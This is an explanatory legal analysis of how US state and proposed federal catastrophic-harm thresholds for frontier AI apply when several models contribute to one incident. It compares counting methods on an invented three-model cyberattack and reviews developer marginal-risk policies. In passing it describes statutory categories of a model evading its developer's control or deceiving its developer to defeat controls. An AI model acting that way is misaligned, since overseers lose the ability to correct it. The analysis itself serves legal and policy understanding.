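# Catastrophic-harm thresholds when several AI models or developers are involved in one incident

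## The harm thresholds and how several models can enter one incident

Catastrophic-harm thresholds in AI law set how large a possible disaster must be before a model's developer takes on special duties. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The largest developers must assess whether their models could help cause harm on that scale in a single incident, and any developer of a sufficiently powerful model must notify the state if such harm occurs.

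Legislators wrote these definitions around one developer and one model, but an attack may involve several. An attacker could plan with one company's chatbot, write code with another company's model, and run a third, downloaded model on a private computer. The statutes contain no express rule for applying the harm threshold to each model. For every model that materially contributed, lawyers could compare the threshold with the incident's total harm (the whole-harm reading) or with only the part of the harm they assign to that model (the share reading). They could instead consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. A legislature could also write a pooled threshold, which applies to the combined harm of several models. By December 2026, no court or agency had ruled on which method the state laws require.

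### What California counts as a catastrophic risk

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, gives the full text. The act covers frontier models, which are foundation models (general-purpose models adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

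Section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in codified form, defines catastrophic risk. The definition starts from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Because storage is included, a developer that keeps a model on a badly protected server can create a catastrophic risk without releasing anything. To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The drafters therefore anticipated that a model might cause harm as one component among others. Even so, the definition refers to a single developer and that developer's own conduct.

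That conduct must result in a "foreseeable and material risk" that it will "materially contribute" to the harm. The act defines neither phrase. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a model can contribute to a harm that also has other causes. "Materially" excludes contributions too slight to count in law, but the act gives no percentage.

An incident meets the act's harm threshold if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so any combination totaling 51 people is enough. Injuries and property damage can't be combined, so an incident with 45 serious injuries and $900 million in damage does not qualify. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The act does not define "serious injury."

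The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model", so a regulator cannot add up unrelated harms over a year to reach the threshold. The phrase leaves open how much one incident can cover, for instance whether a month of attacks on 30 hospitals is one incident or 30. "Single" describes the incident, and nothing in the definition requires that only one model be involved. The definition also refers to a developer's deployment of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model", without stating that the two must be the same model. The natural reading is that they are the same, but the text also permits a reading in which the dangerous conduct could come from another company's frontier model.

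The frontier model in the incident must also have done one of three things:

- provided expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evaded the control of its developer or its user.

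This list narrows the law considerably. If a criminal directs a cyberattack step by step and a model only writes the code, the clause on unsupervised conduct does not apply, however many people the attack injures. The weapons clause does not mention cyber weapons. If a model's mistaken advice leads to an explosion at a chemical plant, that would normally fall outside the list too.

The definition excludes risk from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, in a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and cases in which a frontier model worked "in combination with other software" but did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion is the closest the act comes to addressing several models. The act does not define "software", but a second AI model fits the ordinary meaning of the word. On that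 reading, the definition does not cover a developer whose model played no material part, and by implication it still covers a developer whose model did, even if other software took part. The exclusion provides no way to divide the harm between the two.

SB 53 puts a second version of the definition in the state's Labor Code to protect whistleblowers. This version has the same numbers but refers to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model". The law can therefore protect a safety employee at a frontier developer who warns of a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, which the main definition does not cover.

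### The same definition in New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature replaced its 2025 wording with California's. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's numbers, list of conduct and exclusions practically word for word, and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. Small differences remain elsewhere. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's text does not count giving a third party access to a model mainly for research as deployment, an exception that California limits to development and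 evaluation.

Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's was in force. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Its main new requirement is an independent auditor, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, calls the act the first state AI law to require one.

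The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would carry the definition into federal law with some changes. The bill keeps the two numerical thresholds, the phrase "materially contribute" and the single-incident requirement. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause and replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available", so a cyberattack under close human direction could qualify if a model had supplied non-public help in building the weapon. The bill also sets different size classes. A large frontier developer would be one that, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one would need revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

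The bill, H.R. 9925, was not law in early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), records its referral to two House committees that day and no later step. Section 9 of the original bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

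Trahan has since changed her position. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she released an outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but ten days later she had still not released the full new text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

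No other federal statute has displaced the state laws. The executive branch has tried to weaken state AI regulation without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, a White House legislative framework, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. On 2 December 2026, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. SB 53 gives way to federal law to the extent that federal law preempts it, so a future act of Congress could change this quickly.

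### What the threshold triggers

SB 53's harm thresholds are part of its definition of "catastrophic risk", a term used in most of the act's duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased models. The company chooses the capability thresholds itself. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risk from its internal use of its models, by default every three months.

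Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and, like the large ones, must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. One kind of incident, harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", depends directly on the threshold. The other kinds do not require 51 victims. A developer must report the theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or loss of control over a model, if it leads to a death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In an incident with several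 models, one developer may therefore have to report for a reason that does not depend on how the harm is counted.

In California, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither state's act lists contributing to a catastrophe as a violation in itself, and neither forbids a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Section 8 of the federal bill would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying the order.

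Crossing the threshold also does not oblige a developer to pay victims. The New York act creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue for a breach of it, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the Illinois act in the same way. California and New York both leave rights and remedies under other law untouched. Victims seeking compensation have to rely on that other law, chiefly negligence and product liability, which require no minimum number of victims.

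### When other developers' models matter

Before release, no harm has occurred that could be divided among the models or developers involved, so the developer has to forecast it using scenarios and probabilities. It can foresee that attackers will use other models too, but not which ones, so it has to make assumptions about what competing and freely downloadable models can do. Those assumptions can raise or lower the estimate. A model that looks harmless alone may be dangerous if it supplies a capability the others lack, while one that offers only what five others already offer may seem to add little. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to such assessments but leaves the method largely to the company.

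After an incident, each frontier developer has to decide whether a reportable event has occurred that pertains to one or more of its own models. The number of victims may be public by then, but a developer usually sees only its own service's records and may not know which other models were involved. Two developers could each have to report the same event, and neither the California act nor the New York act provides for a joint report or assigns the task to one of them. A developer whose model falls below the computing threshold does not have to file a report for that model, though California encourages it to.

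In a damages claim, a court decides on evidence whether a defendant caused a loss and how much of it the defendant must pay. When several models are involved, a developer has an interest in blaming the other models. New York's RAISE Act expressly provides that it does not prevent a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, but this clause does not decide whether that argument succeeds.

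The answer at one of these moments does not determine the answer at the others. A developer may carefully forecast low risk and still have to report an incident a year later. It may then owe the victims nothing, because it took reasonable care or a court finds the causal link too weak. A developer could also owe damages to a single victim of an attack whose harm falls far below the threshold.

### Four ways for several models to enter one incident

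Models can work in sequence, each using the previous one's output as its input. An attacker might use one model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, a second to write a program that exploits the flaw, and a third to spread the program. If every step is necessary, each model is a but-for cause of the entire harm, meaning the harm would not have happened without it.

Models can also work in parallel, doing the same kind of task at the same time. If each model attacks its own set of targets, investigators may be able to match victims to models. If several models attack the same target and any one of them would have been enough to cause the damage, removing any single model would not have prevented it, so none of them counts as a cause under the but-for test.

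One model can derive from another. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can run or modify. A second developer may train it further, or a user may remove its safeguards. A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which is called distillation. An incident may then involve only the later model, even though two developers contributed to its capabilities. California's definition of deployment, which refers to modification and copying, covers releasing a frontier model for such reuse, but it does not settle how much of the later harm counts against the original developer.

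Finally, models can interact as agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software tools. Agents may exchange messages, divide work and respond to one another's actions. Their owners may not know each other or have planned for the agents to interact. Harm can then result from the interaction even when no single output looks dangerous on its own.

Real incidents may mix these patterns, and the pattern affects how easily anyone can divide the harm among the models. The harm may be divisible by victim when the models had separate targets, but not when each carried out a necessary step in a chain. In an exchange between agents, it may be unclear even which model acted first.

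### An invented example

The following invented case allows a comparison of the different ways of counting. A cyberattack that uses three models, with no human supervision, seriously injures 90 people. Models A and B are closed frontier models from different developers, who have not published the weights. C is an open-weight model below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The attack would have seriously injured 70 people without A, 60 without B, and 10 with C alone.

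## Counting the whole harm or each model's share

In the invented attack, which involves frontier models A and B and the open-weight model C, 90 people are seriously injured. Suppose A and B each contributed materially, which is a separate and difficult question. If each developer counts all 90 injuries, both meet the threshold of more than 50 people. If each counts only its own model's share, both may fall below the threshold, and then neither would have to report the attack as a catastrophe.

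The text permits both methods. No one explicitly supports either in the committee analyses, industry letters and legal commentary that come closest to the question, so the arguments are mostly ones a lawyer could make from the wording.

### The wording that favours the whole harm

The definition sets its thresholds in victims and dollars. In the codified text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the developer's conduct must "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". This requires at least 51 people dead or seriously injured, and nothing in the wording provides for multiplying the number of victims by the model's share of the blame. Multiplying would also give a strange result. A model with 40 percent of the responsibility for 90 injuries would be assigned 36 injured people, although nobody could identify which 36.

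The verb "contribute" also matters, because it presupposes that an outcome has other causes. Legislators who wanted to cover only what a model does by itself could have written "cause". A donor who gives $30 to a fund that raises $90 has contributed to raising $90, and the size of the gift is a separate fact. Likewise, the definition sets a number for the size of the harm, but describes the size of the contribution only with the word "materially". Under the share reading, a small contribution would help the developer twice, because it might not be material and would also reduce the harm that counts.

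The exclusion for other software also supports counting the whole harm. It applies only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", which is a yes-or-no test. The drafters had combined causes in mind and could have excluded the part of the harm that came from the other software, but did not. A lawyer arguing for shares could answer that the drafters were thinking of a model that had almost nothing to do with the harm, so their silence about dividing it is weak evidence.

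Dividing the harm among models would also allow an incident of any size to stay within the threshold if enough models took part. If ten models contribute equally, an incident can injure 500 people or destroy $10 billion of property without any model's share exceeding the threshold. With 20 models, the figures are 1,000 people and $20 billion. An attacker who spread the work across more models would move every developer further from the threshold.

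Developers would still have to report some of those incidents on other grounds, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. But a model that attacks a hospital on its user's orders, without supervision, may be neither stolen nor out of control, so the harm threshold may be the only ground for a report.

New York's reporting rules make it hard for a developer to calculate its share of the harm in time. A developer has 72 hours to report after it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It need not mention other companies' models or the developer's share of the harm. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one, so it could base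 the first report on the whole harm and correct the details later.

A developer that favoured counting only each model's share of the harm would argue that the 72-hour reporting period doesn't start until it knows its own share. The wording allows that argument, but accepting it would in practice delay the report until investigators had reconstructed the attack. The act's findings describe timely reporting as essential for keeping the authorities informed.

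### Whether "a frontier model" can mean several

The definition refers to "a single incident involving a frontier model". A developer might argue that the singular keeps out an incident with two frontier models. The argument is weak even on ordinary English, because an incident that involves two models does involve a model. General statutes on interpretation weaken it further:

- In California, section 16 of the Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's main definition, provides that the singular includes the plural and the plural the singular. Counsel Stack's *California § 16* (1937) gives the text. Section 8 of the same code, printed in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009), applies such general provisions "unless the context otherwise requires".
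- New York's General Construction Law has the same rule in section 35, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Number, singular and plural* (2014). Section 110, in the New York State Senate's *Application of chapter* (2014), sets the rule aside where a statute's general object, its context or another law points to a different meaning.
- For acts of Congress, section 1 of title 1 of the U.S. Code, in the text from GPO, the federal government's publishing office, extends singular words to several persons, parties or things unless the context indicates otherwise. It would matter here only if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill.

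A developer could argue that the exceptions for context in the singular-plural rules apply here. Each duty in the state acts falls on one developer at a time. New York's reporting clause covers incidents that pertain to "one or more of its frontier models", which suggests that the drafters wrote out the plural when they wanted it and limited it to the developer's own models. This argument is reasonable for the duties but less persuasive for the incident, since legislatures enact singular-plural rules so that drafters need not write "one or more" everywhere.

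The federal case *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021) shows a limit of such a rule. The government had sent an immigrant the required details about a removal hearing in two documents, and it argued that together they were "a notice to appear". The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. According to the summary published with the decision, the federal rule lets "a notice" apply to ten notices, but it does not let one notice consist of several documents. By analogy, "a frontier model" can refer to both A and B, but it does not let a regulator treat them as one frontier model and add their effects together. State courts need not follow the decision when interpreting their own states' rules, though they may find its reasoning useful.

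The plural rules therefore keep an incident with several models inside the definition, but they don't determine how much of its harm counts for A. A lawyer who favours counting only each model's share can accept all of these rules and still divide the 90 injuries among the models.

### Drafting history and early descriptions

The version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed for a hearing on 16 July 2025 required harm to more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage, which could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, legislators had halved the number of people and shortened the phrase to "a single incident". The lower number widened the definition, but the shorter phrase narrowed the range of events that a regulator could treat as one. Both versions kept "materially contribute", and neither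 divided the harm among contributors. This mildly supports the whole-harm reading. The support would be stronger if someone had raised the question of several models and the legislature had rejected dividing the harm.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, summarises catastrophic risks as "those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". Under this wording, the threshold applies to the total harm from the incident. However, the summary is too loose to be strong evidence for that reading, because it omits serious injuries and the word "contribute", both of which appear in the analysis's fuller account of the definition.

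Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a closer paraphrase in a letter of support that the committee printed, describing catastrophic risks as ones that could "foreseeably and materially contribute to a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Under this wording, the mass casualties result from the whole incident, and the model only contributes to it. But Anthropic was urging legislators to pass the bill and did not discuss how to count the harm when several models are involved.

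The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet came closer to the subject in a joint letter that the committee also printed. They complained that SB 53 ignored the "complexity of the AI value chain", in which other companies adapt and fine-tune a developer's model. The business groups wanted the bill to exempt the original developer from obligations for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, and warned that otherwise "accountability will be muddled". The definitions California enacted contain no such exemption.

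The letter suggests that the groups did not think the text already limited each developer to its own share of the harm, since a developer with that protection would have less need of an exemption. But they asked the legislature to remove a class of models from a developer's duties, which is different from dividing the victims of one attack. Their word "muddled" could also mean that they found the text either unclear or too broad.

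New York's amendments concern causation more than counting. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, the amendments removed language requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". This may make it easier to connect a developer to a harm, but it doesn't establish whether that developer must count all the victims or only some of them.

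Other commentary is even less exact. Wharton's *SB 53*, by Jon Iwry, uses "cause" where the statute has "contribute", the word on which much of this dispute depends. It also puts the minimum number of victims at 50, while the statute requires more than 50. Iwry was outlining the act for companies and took no position on incidents involving several models. His phrasing would not help a developer with exactly 50 victims, or one whose model was the third cause of 90 injuries.

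### Counting victim by victim

A narrower form of the whole-harm reading counts harm victim by victim. The definition refers to contributing to the death or injury of more than 50 people, which can be read as requiring the model to have contributed to each death or injury counted. This method excludes anyone the model had no part in harming, but counts every other victim in full, however many other models also contributed.

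Suppose A attacks one group of hospitals and seriously injures 48 people, while B attacks another group and injures 42. C injures no one. A broad whole-harm count assigns all 90 injuries to both A and B, because each contributed materially to the incident. The victim-by-victim count assigns 48 to A and 42 to B, so neither passes the threshold.

The difference comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people." If 90 guests each bring a dish to a party, each has contributed to feeding 90 people, even if only three tasted a particular guest's dish. One can also say that each guest helped feed only the people who ate their dish. The broad form treats the casualties as one collective result, which fits the exclusion's reference to "the harm" as a single thing. The narrow form relies on the fact that death and injury happen to individuals,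 so a model that never affected a patient did not contribute to that patient's injury.

The narrow form is easier for a developer to accept because it excludes harm caused by other developers' models. Its weakness is that two models, A and B, with separate targets can injure 90 people in a coordinated attack without either developer passing the threshold. A lawyer for the state would then argue that A and B had helped each other, perhaps because A's attack distracted the security staff who might have stopped B. A's developer might argue instead that the attack was really two incidents, one with 48 victims and one with 42. If a court accepted that, each incident would fall below the threshold even under the broad count.

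The order of the steps can also make the counts unequal. If A breaks into a shared network and B then uses that access to injure its 42 victims, A has contributed to those injuries as well as its own 48, so A's count rises to 90 while B's stays at 42. A model used early in a chain may therefore pass the threshold when a later one does not, even if the later one did the more visible damage.

The same applies to property damage. If an attack destroys $1.4 billion of property and A had a part in only $800 million of it, A exceeds the $1 billion threshold under the broad count but not under the narrow one. Sorting the losses by owner may be easier than deciding which model injured a patient.

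In the original example, the narrow count is also 90 for each of A and B, provided that each model contributed to every injury. That assumption needs care, because 70 people would have been injured even without A. If a court counted only victims who would otherwise have been unharmed, the count would fall to 20 for A and 30 for B. Whether a court would do this depends on the test for material contribution. This approach leads toward a marginal count, which includes only the harm a model adds beyond what the existing alternatives would have caused.

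### The case for shares

A lawyer arguing for shares would begin with the definition of catastrophic risk, which describes a risk that one developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model creates. A reportable incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which the lawyer could read as only the harm that results from that developer's risk. Harm from what B's developer did would then count toward B's share.

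This argument supports leaving out victims whom A never affected. It is harder to extend to a person whose injury required both models, because that injury resulted from both A's risk and B's, and nothing in the phrase "resulting from" divides it between them. The lawyer can therefore rely on the wording to justify a victim-by-victim count, but needs some other justification for counting only a fraction of a person.

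Counting only each model's share makes classification more predictable for developers. A developer can test its own model and improve its safeguards, but it usually can't inspect a rival's unreleased model or fix a rival's weak safeguards. Suppose the threshold is more than 50 injuries, and a model's contribution to an attack can never injure more than 20 people. Under the broad whole-harm reading, the model could still pass the threshold if other models in the same attack injured 31 more. Its developer might then reclassify an unchanged capability from tolerable to catastrophic because another company released a new model.

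The word "foreseeable" partly addresses this complaint. A developer can foresee that attackers will combine tools without knowing which rival model they will choose. If nobody could have expected a particular combination, the developer can argue that it posed no "foreseeable" risk, and so there was no catastrophic risk to materialise. The definition therefore gives developers some protection against surprises without dividing the victims among the models. It doesn't protect them from foreseeable changes in rivals' models, which may be the more common problem.

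Another argument for shares is fairness, since the broad reading gives a model responsible for a tenth of the injuries the same count as one responsible for most of them. Under that reading, A's and B's reports would also each list the same 90 victims, and someone who added the figures would get 180. Shares avoid this because they add up to the actual number of victims.

How much the unfairness matters depends on the consequences of passing the threshold. Under the state acts, these are mainly assessment and reporting. Two reports about one attack are not unfair to either company, and a careful official can match them by date. A developer that reports 90 injuries has not agreed to compensate 90 people, since courts divide damages under separate rules. Fairness would matter more if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would allow a model to be suspended. A suspension can cost a company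 far more than a report, so the company would have better reason to object that another developer's model had created most of the danger.

One sentence in the findings of New York's act is poor support for dividing the harm, although a developer might quote it to argue that its duties should match its own part in a disaster. The New York State Legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and a risk of 90 injuries has a larger scale than a risk of 35. The same sentence refers to "collective safety".

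A large developer could adopt a share method before any court considers it, by stating in its published framework that it counts only the harm it expects to be attributable to its model. The state's Attorney General could object that the company was assessing a smaller risk than the one in the statute. In the meantime, the company would have to follow its published method.

### New York's clause on other responsible parties

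Section 1427(3) of New York's act leaves a large frontier developer free to blame others for harm, which seems at first to directly support counting only each model's share. The developer of model A could argue that injuries it attributes to model B should not count toward A's threshold.

The rest of the clause makes that hard to maintain. The clause covers harm "resulting from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident". It therefore applies only once such a risk or incident exists, and a developer who used it to show that there was none would be reasoning in a circle. The drafters also wrote of "alleged" harm, which is the language of lawsuits. They placed the clause in the section on violations, directly after the paragraphs on civil penalties and on the absence of a private right to sue.

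The clause's scope is another obstacle, because only large frontier developers can invoke it, while the reporting duty also covers smaller ones. If the clause reduced the number of victims that count toward the threshold, two companies could play equal parts in an attack but face different thresholds, and the richer company would get the more lenient one. California's act has the same definition of catastrophic risk but no matching clause, so the same definition would also produce different counts in the two states. Legislators probably didn't intend either result when they amended New York's act to follow California's.

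The clause is more naturally used in disputes about blame, such as when victims sue under negligence or product liability law. It creates no defence even there, but it stops anyone from reading the RAISE Act as barring the developer from arguing that the harm had other causes.

The clause matters less in a penalty case. A developer that failed to report an attack has committed a violation even if another company caused most of the injuries. It might cite the other company's role to argue for a smaller penalty, because the size depends on the severity of the violation, but that argument doesn't change the count of 90 injuries.

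### Working out the shares

Counting each model's share requires a way to calculate it. Dividing the harm equally is simple and would assign 30 injuries to each model in the example, but it treats a model that did a great deal the same as one that did little. A better-known method comes from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic interaction, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the result of joint action among the participants.

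To find a model's Shapley value, an analyst imagines the models joining the attack one at a time. For each possible order, the analyst records how many injuries the model adds when it joins. The average of these numbers is the model's share of the harm. A model that never adds anything receives zero, two models that always add the same amount receive equal shares, and the shares sum to the total harm.

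The example supplies four figures for this. C alone would injure 10 people, A and C together 60, B and C together 70, and all three 90. Treat C as already present, since anyone can download it, and assign the first 10 injuries to it. Two orders remain for the other models:

- If A joins before B, A raises the number from 10 to 60 and adds 50. B then raises it from 60 to 90 and adds 30.
- If B joins before A, B raises the number from 10 to 70 and adds 60. A then raises it from 70 to 90 and adds 20.

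A's share is the average of 50 and 20, which is 35. B's is the average of 30 and 60, which is 45. C's is 10. The three shares add up to the full 90, and no model's share exceeds 50.

The table compares the results with those of the variant in which A and B injure separate groups of 48 and 42 people. The victim-by-victim count for the original example is based on the assumption that both models contributed to every injury.

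| Method | Original example: A | Original example: B | Separate victims: A | Separate victims: B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole incident | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Victim by victim | 90 | 90 | 48 | 42 |
| Shapley share | 35 | 45 | 48 | 42 |

The victim-by-victim count and the Shapley share agree when the models injure separate people, but differ when models injure the same people. Suppose A alone injures 44 people, B alone injures 38, and both together injure another 8. The Shapley method splits the 8 evenly, so the shares are again 48 for A and 42 for B. The victim-by-victim count gives all 8 to each model, for totals of 52 for A and 46 for B. A therefore passes the threshold only under the victim-by-victim count.

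Shapley shares also lack the predictability that made the share reading attractive. Had the attacker used only B and C, the attack would have injured 70 people and B's share would have been 60, above the threshold. Adding A raises the number of injured to 90 but lowers B's share to 45. B's developer would have to report the smaller attack as a catastrophe but not the larger one, although its model did the same thing in both. B's share falls because A and B partly duplicate each other's work, so each adds less when the other is present. A developer can't calculate its share in advance without guessing which other models will be involved, which a whole-harm count also requires.

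The calculated shares also depend on the assumption that C acts first and can do some damage alone. Suppose instead that A and B can injure nobody without C, perhaps because only C will carry out the final step. An analyst who includes C as a full participant then has six orders to average, and the shares become 15 for A, 20 for B and 55 for C. C's share is above 50, but C is below the 10^26 compute threshold and isn't a frontier model, so neither frontier developer would have to report harm above the harm threshold.

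A full calculation by Shapley's method requires the number of victims for every combination of models, including combinations that nobody tried. Three models have eight combinations, counting the one with no models, and ten models have 1,024. Investigators could estimate some of the victim numbers by experiment, but different assumptions would give different shares. The state acts do not name a method for calculating shares, so a developer that relied on its share to stay below the threshold would also have to defend its method.

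## Counting only what a model adds to existing models

A marginal count requires only two estimates, the harm with a given model and the harm without it, which is fewer than Shapley shares require. Only the difference counts against the threshold. The principle is that a developer should be responsible for the difference its model makes, given what other models and tools already offer. If anyone can download a model that gives an attacker the same help, withholding a new one prevents little.

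Developers use this reasoning mainly to decide whether to release a model and how heavily to protect it. A company that accepts the reasoning for those decisions does not necessarily accept it for counting victims under the state laws.

### Anthropic's marginal risk analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic allows such arguments because, in its view, the overall danger depends on many developers. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation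 has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had previously committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, whatever its competitors did. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a collective action problem as the main justification for the rewrite.

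The current policy still requires Anthropic to report absolute risk, meaning the risk that remains after its own safeguards, without any discount for competitors' models. It must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when it believes that its marginal contribution is small. Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then publish:

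- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- what benefits it expects from keeping its models available or advancing them;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

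The policy also ties pauses to competitors' progress. This part covers "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed to match or exceed their overall risk reduction.

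The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* gave a simpler account in February, reporting that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Under the policy itself, a competitor need not have released anything. The commitment to delay can lapse if Anthropic lacks clear evidence that no rival is about to catch up. But the policy does not require Anthropic to proceed, and Anthropic promises to consider a pause in other cases.

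In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". In a second post, he objected that the policy has no check that a model must pass before deployment. The timing of the risk reports supports him. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months rather than with each release, so the board and the trust may not give their extra approval before a particular model reaches the public.

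None of this establishes how Anthropic would count victims under SB 53. A footnote in the policy gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning, with examples such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents.

### OpenAI's fixed baselines and its competitor clause

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compares its models with two baselines. The one it uses to classify dangerous capabilities changes little over time. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it meets several criteria, including that the resulting harm would be "net new". This means that the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm at the same scale and cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its criteria.

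OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons also uses 2021 as its baseline. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A competitor's chatbot released in 2025 therefore doesn't reduce the amount of help attributed to OpenAI's next model. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce expert help, compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

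OpenAI's cyber threshold, unlike its biological one, has no fixed baseline year. A model reaches "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations. If a competitor's model has already removed a bottleneck, a developer could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists, so its own model can't remove it. OpenAI might reject that argument, but the cyber threshold's wording leaves more room for it than the biological threshold's does.

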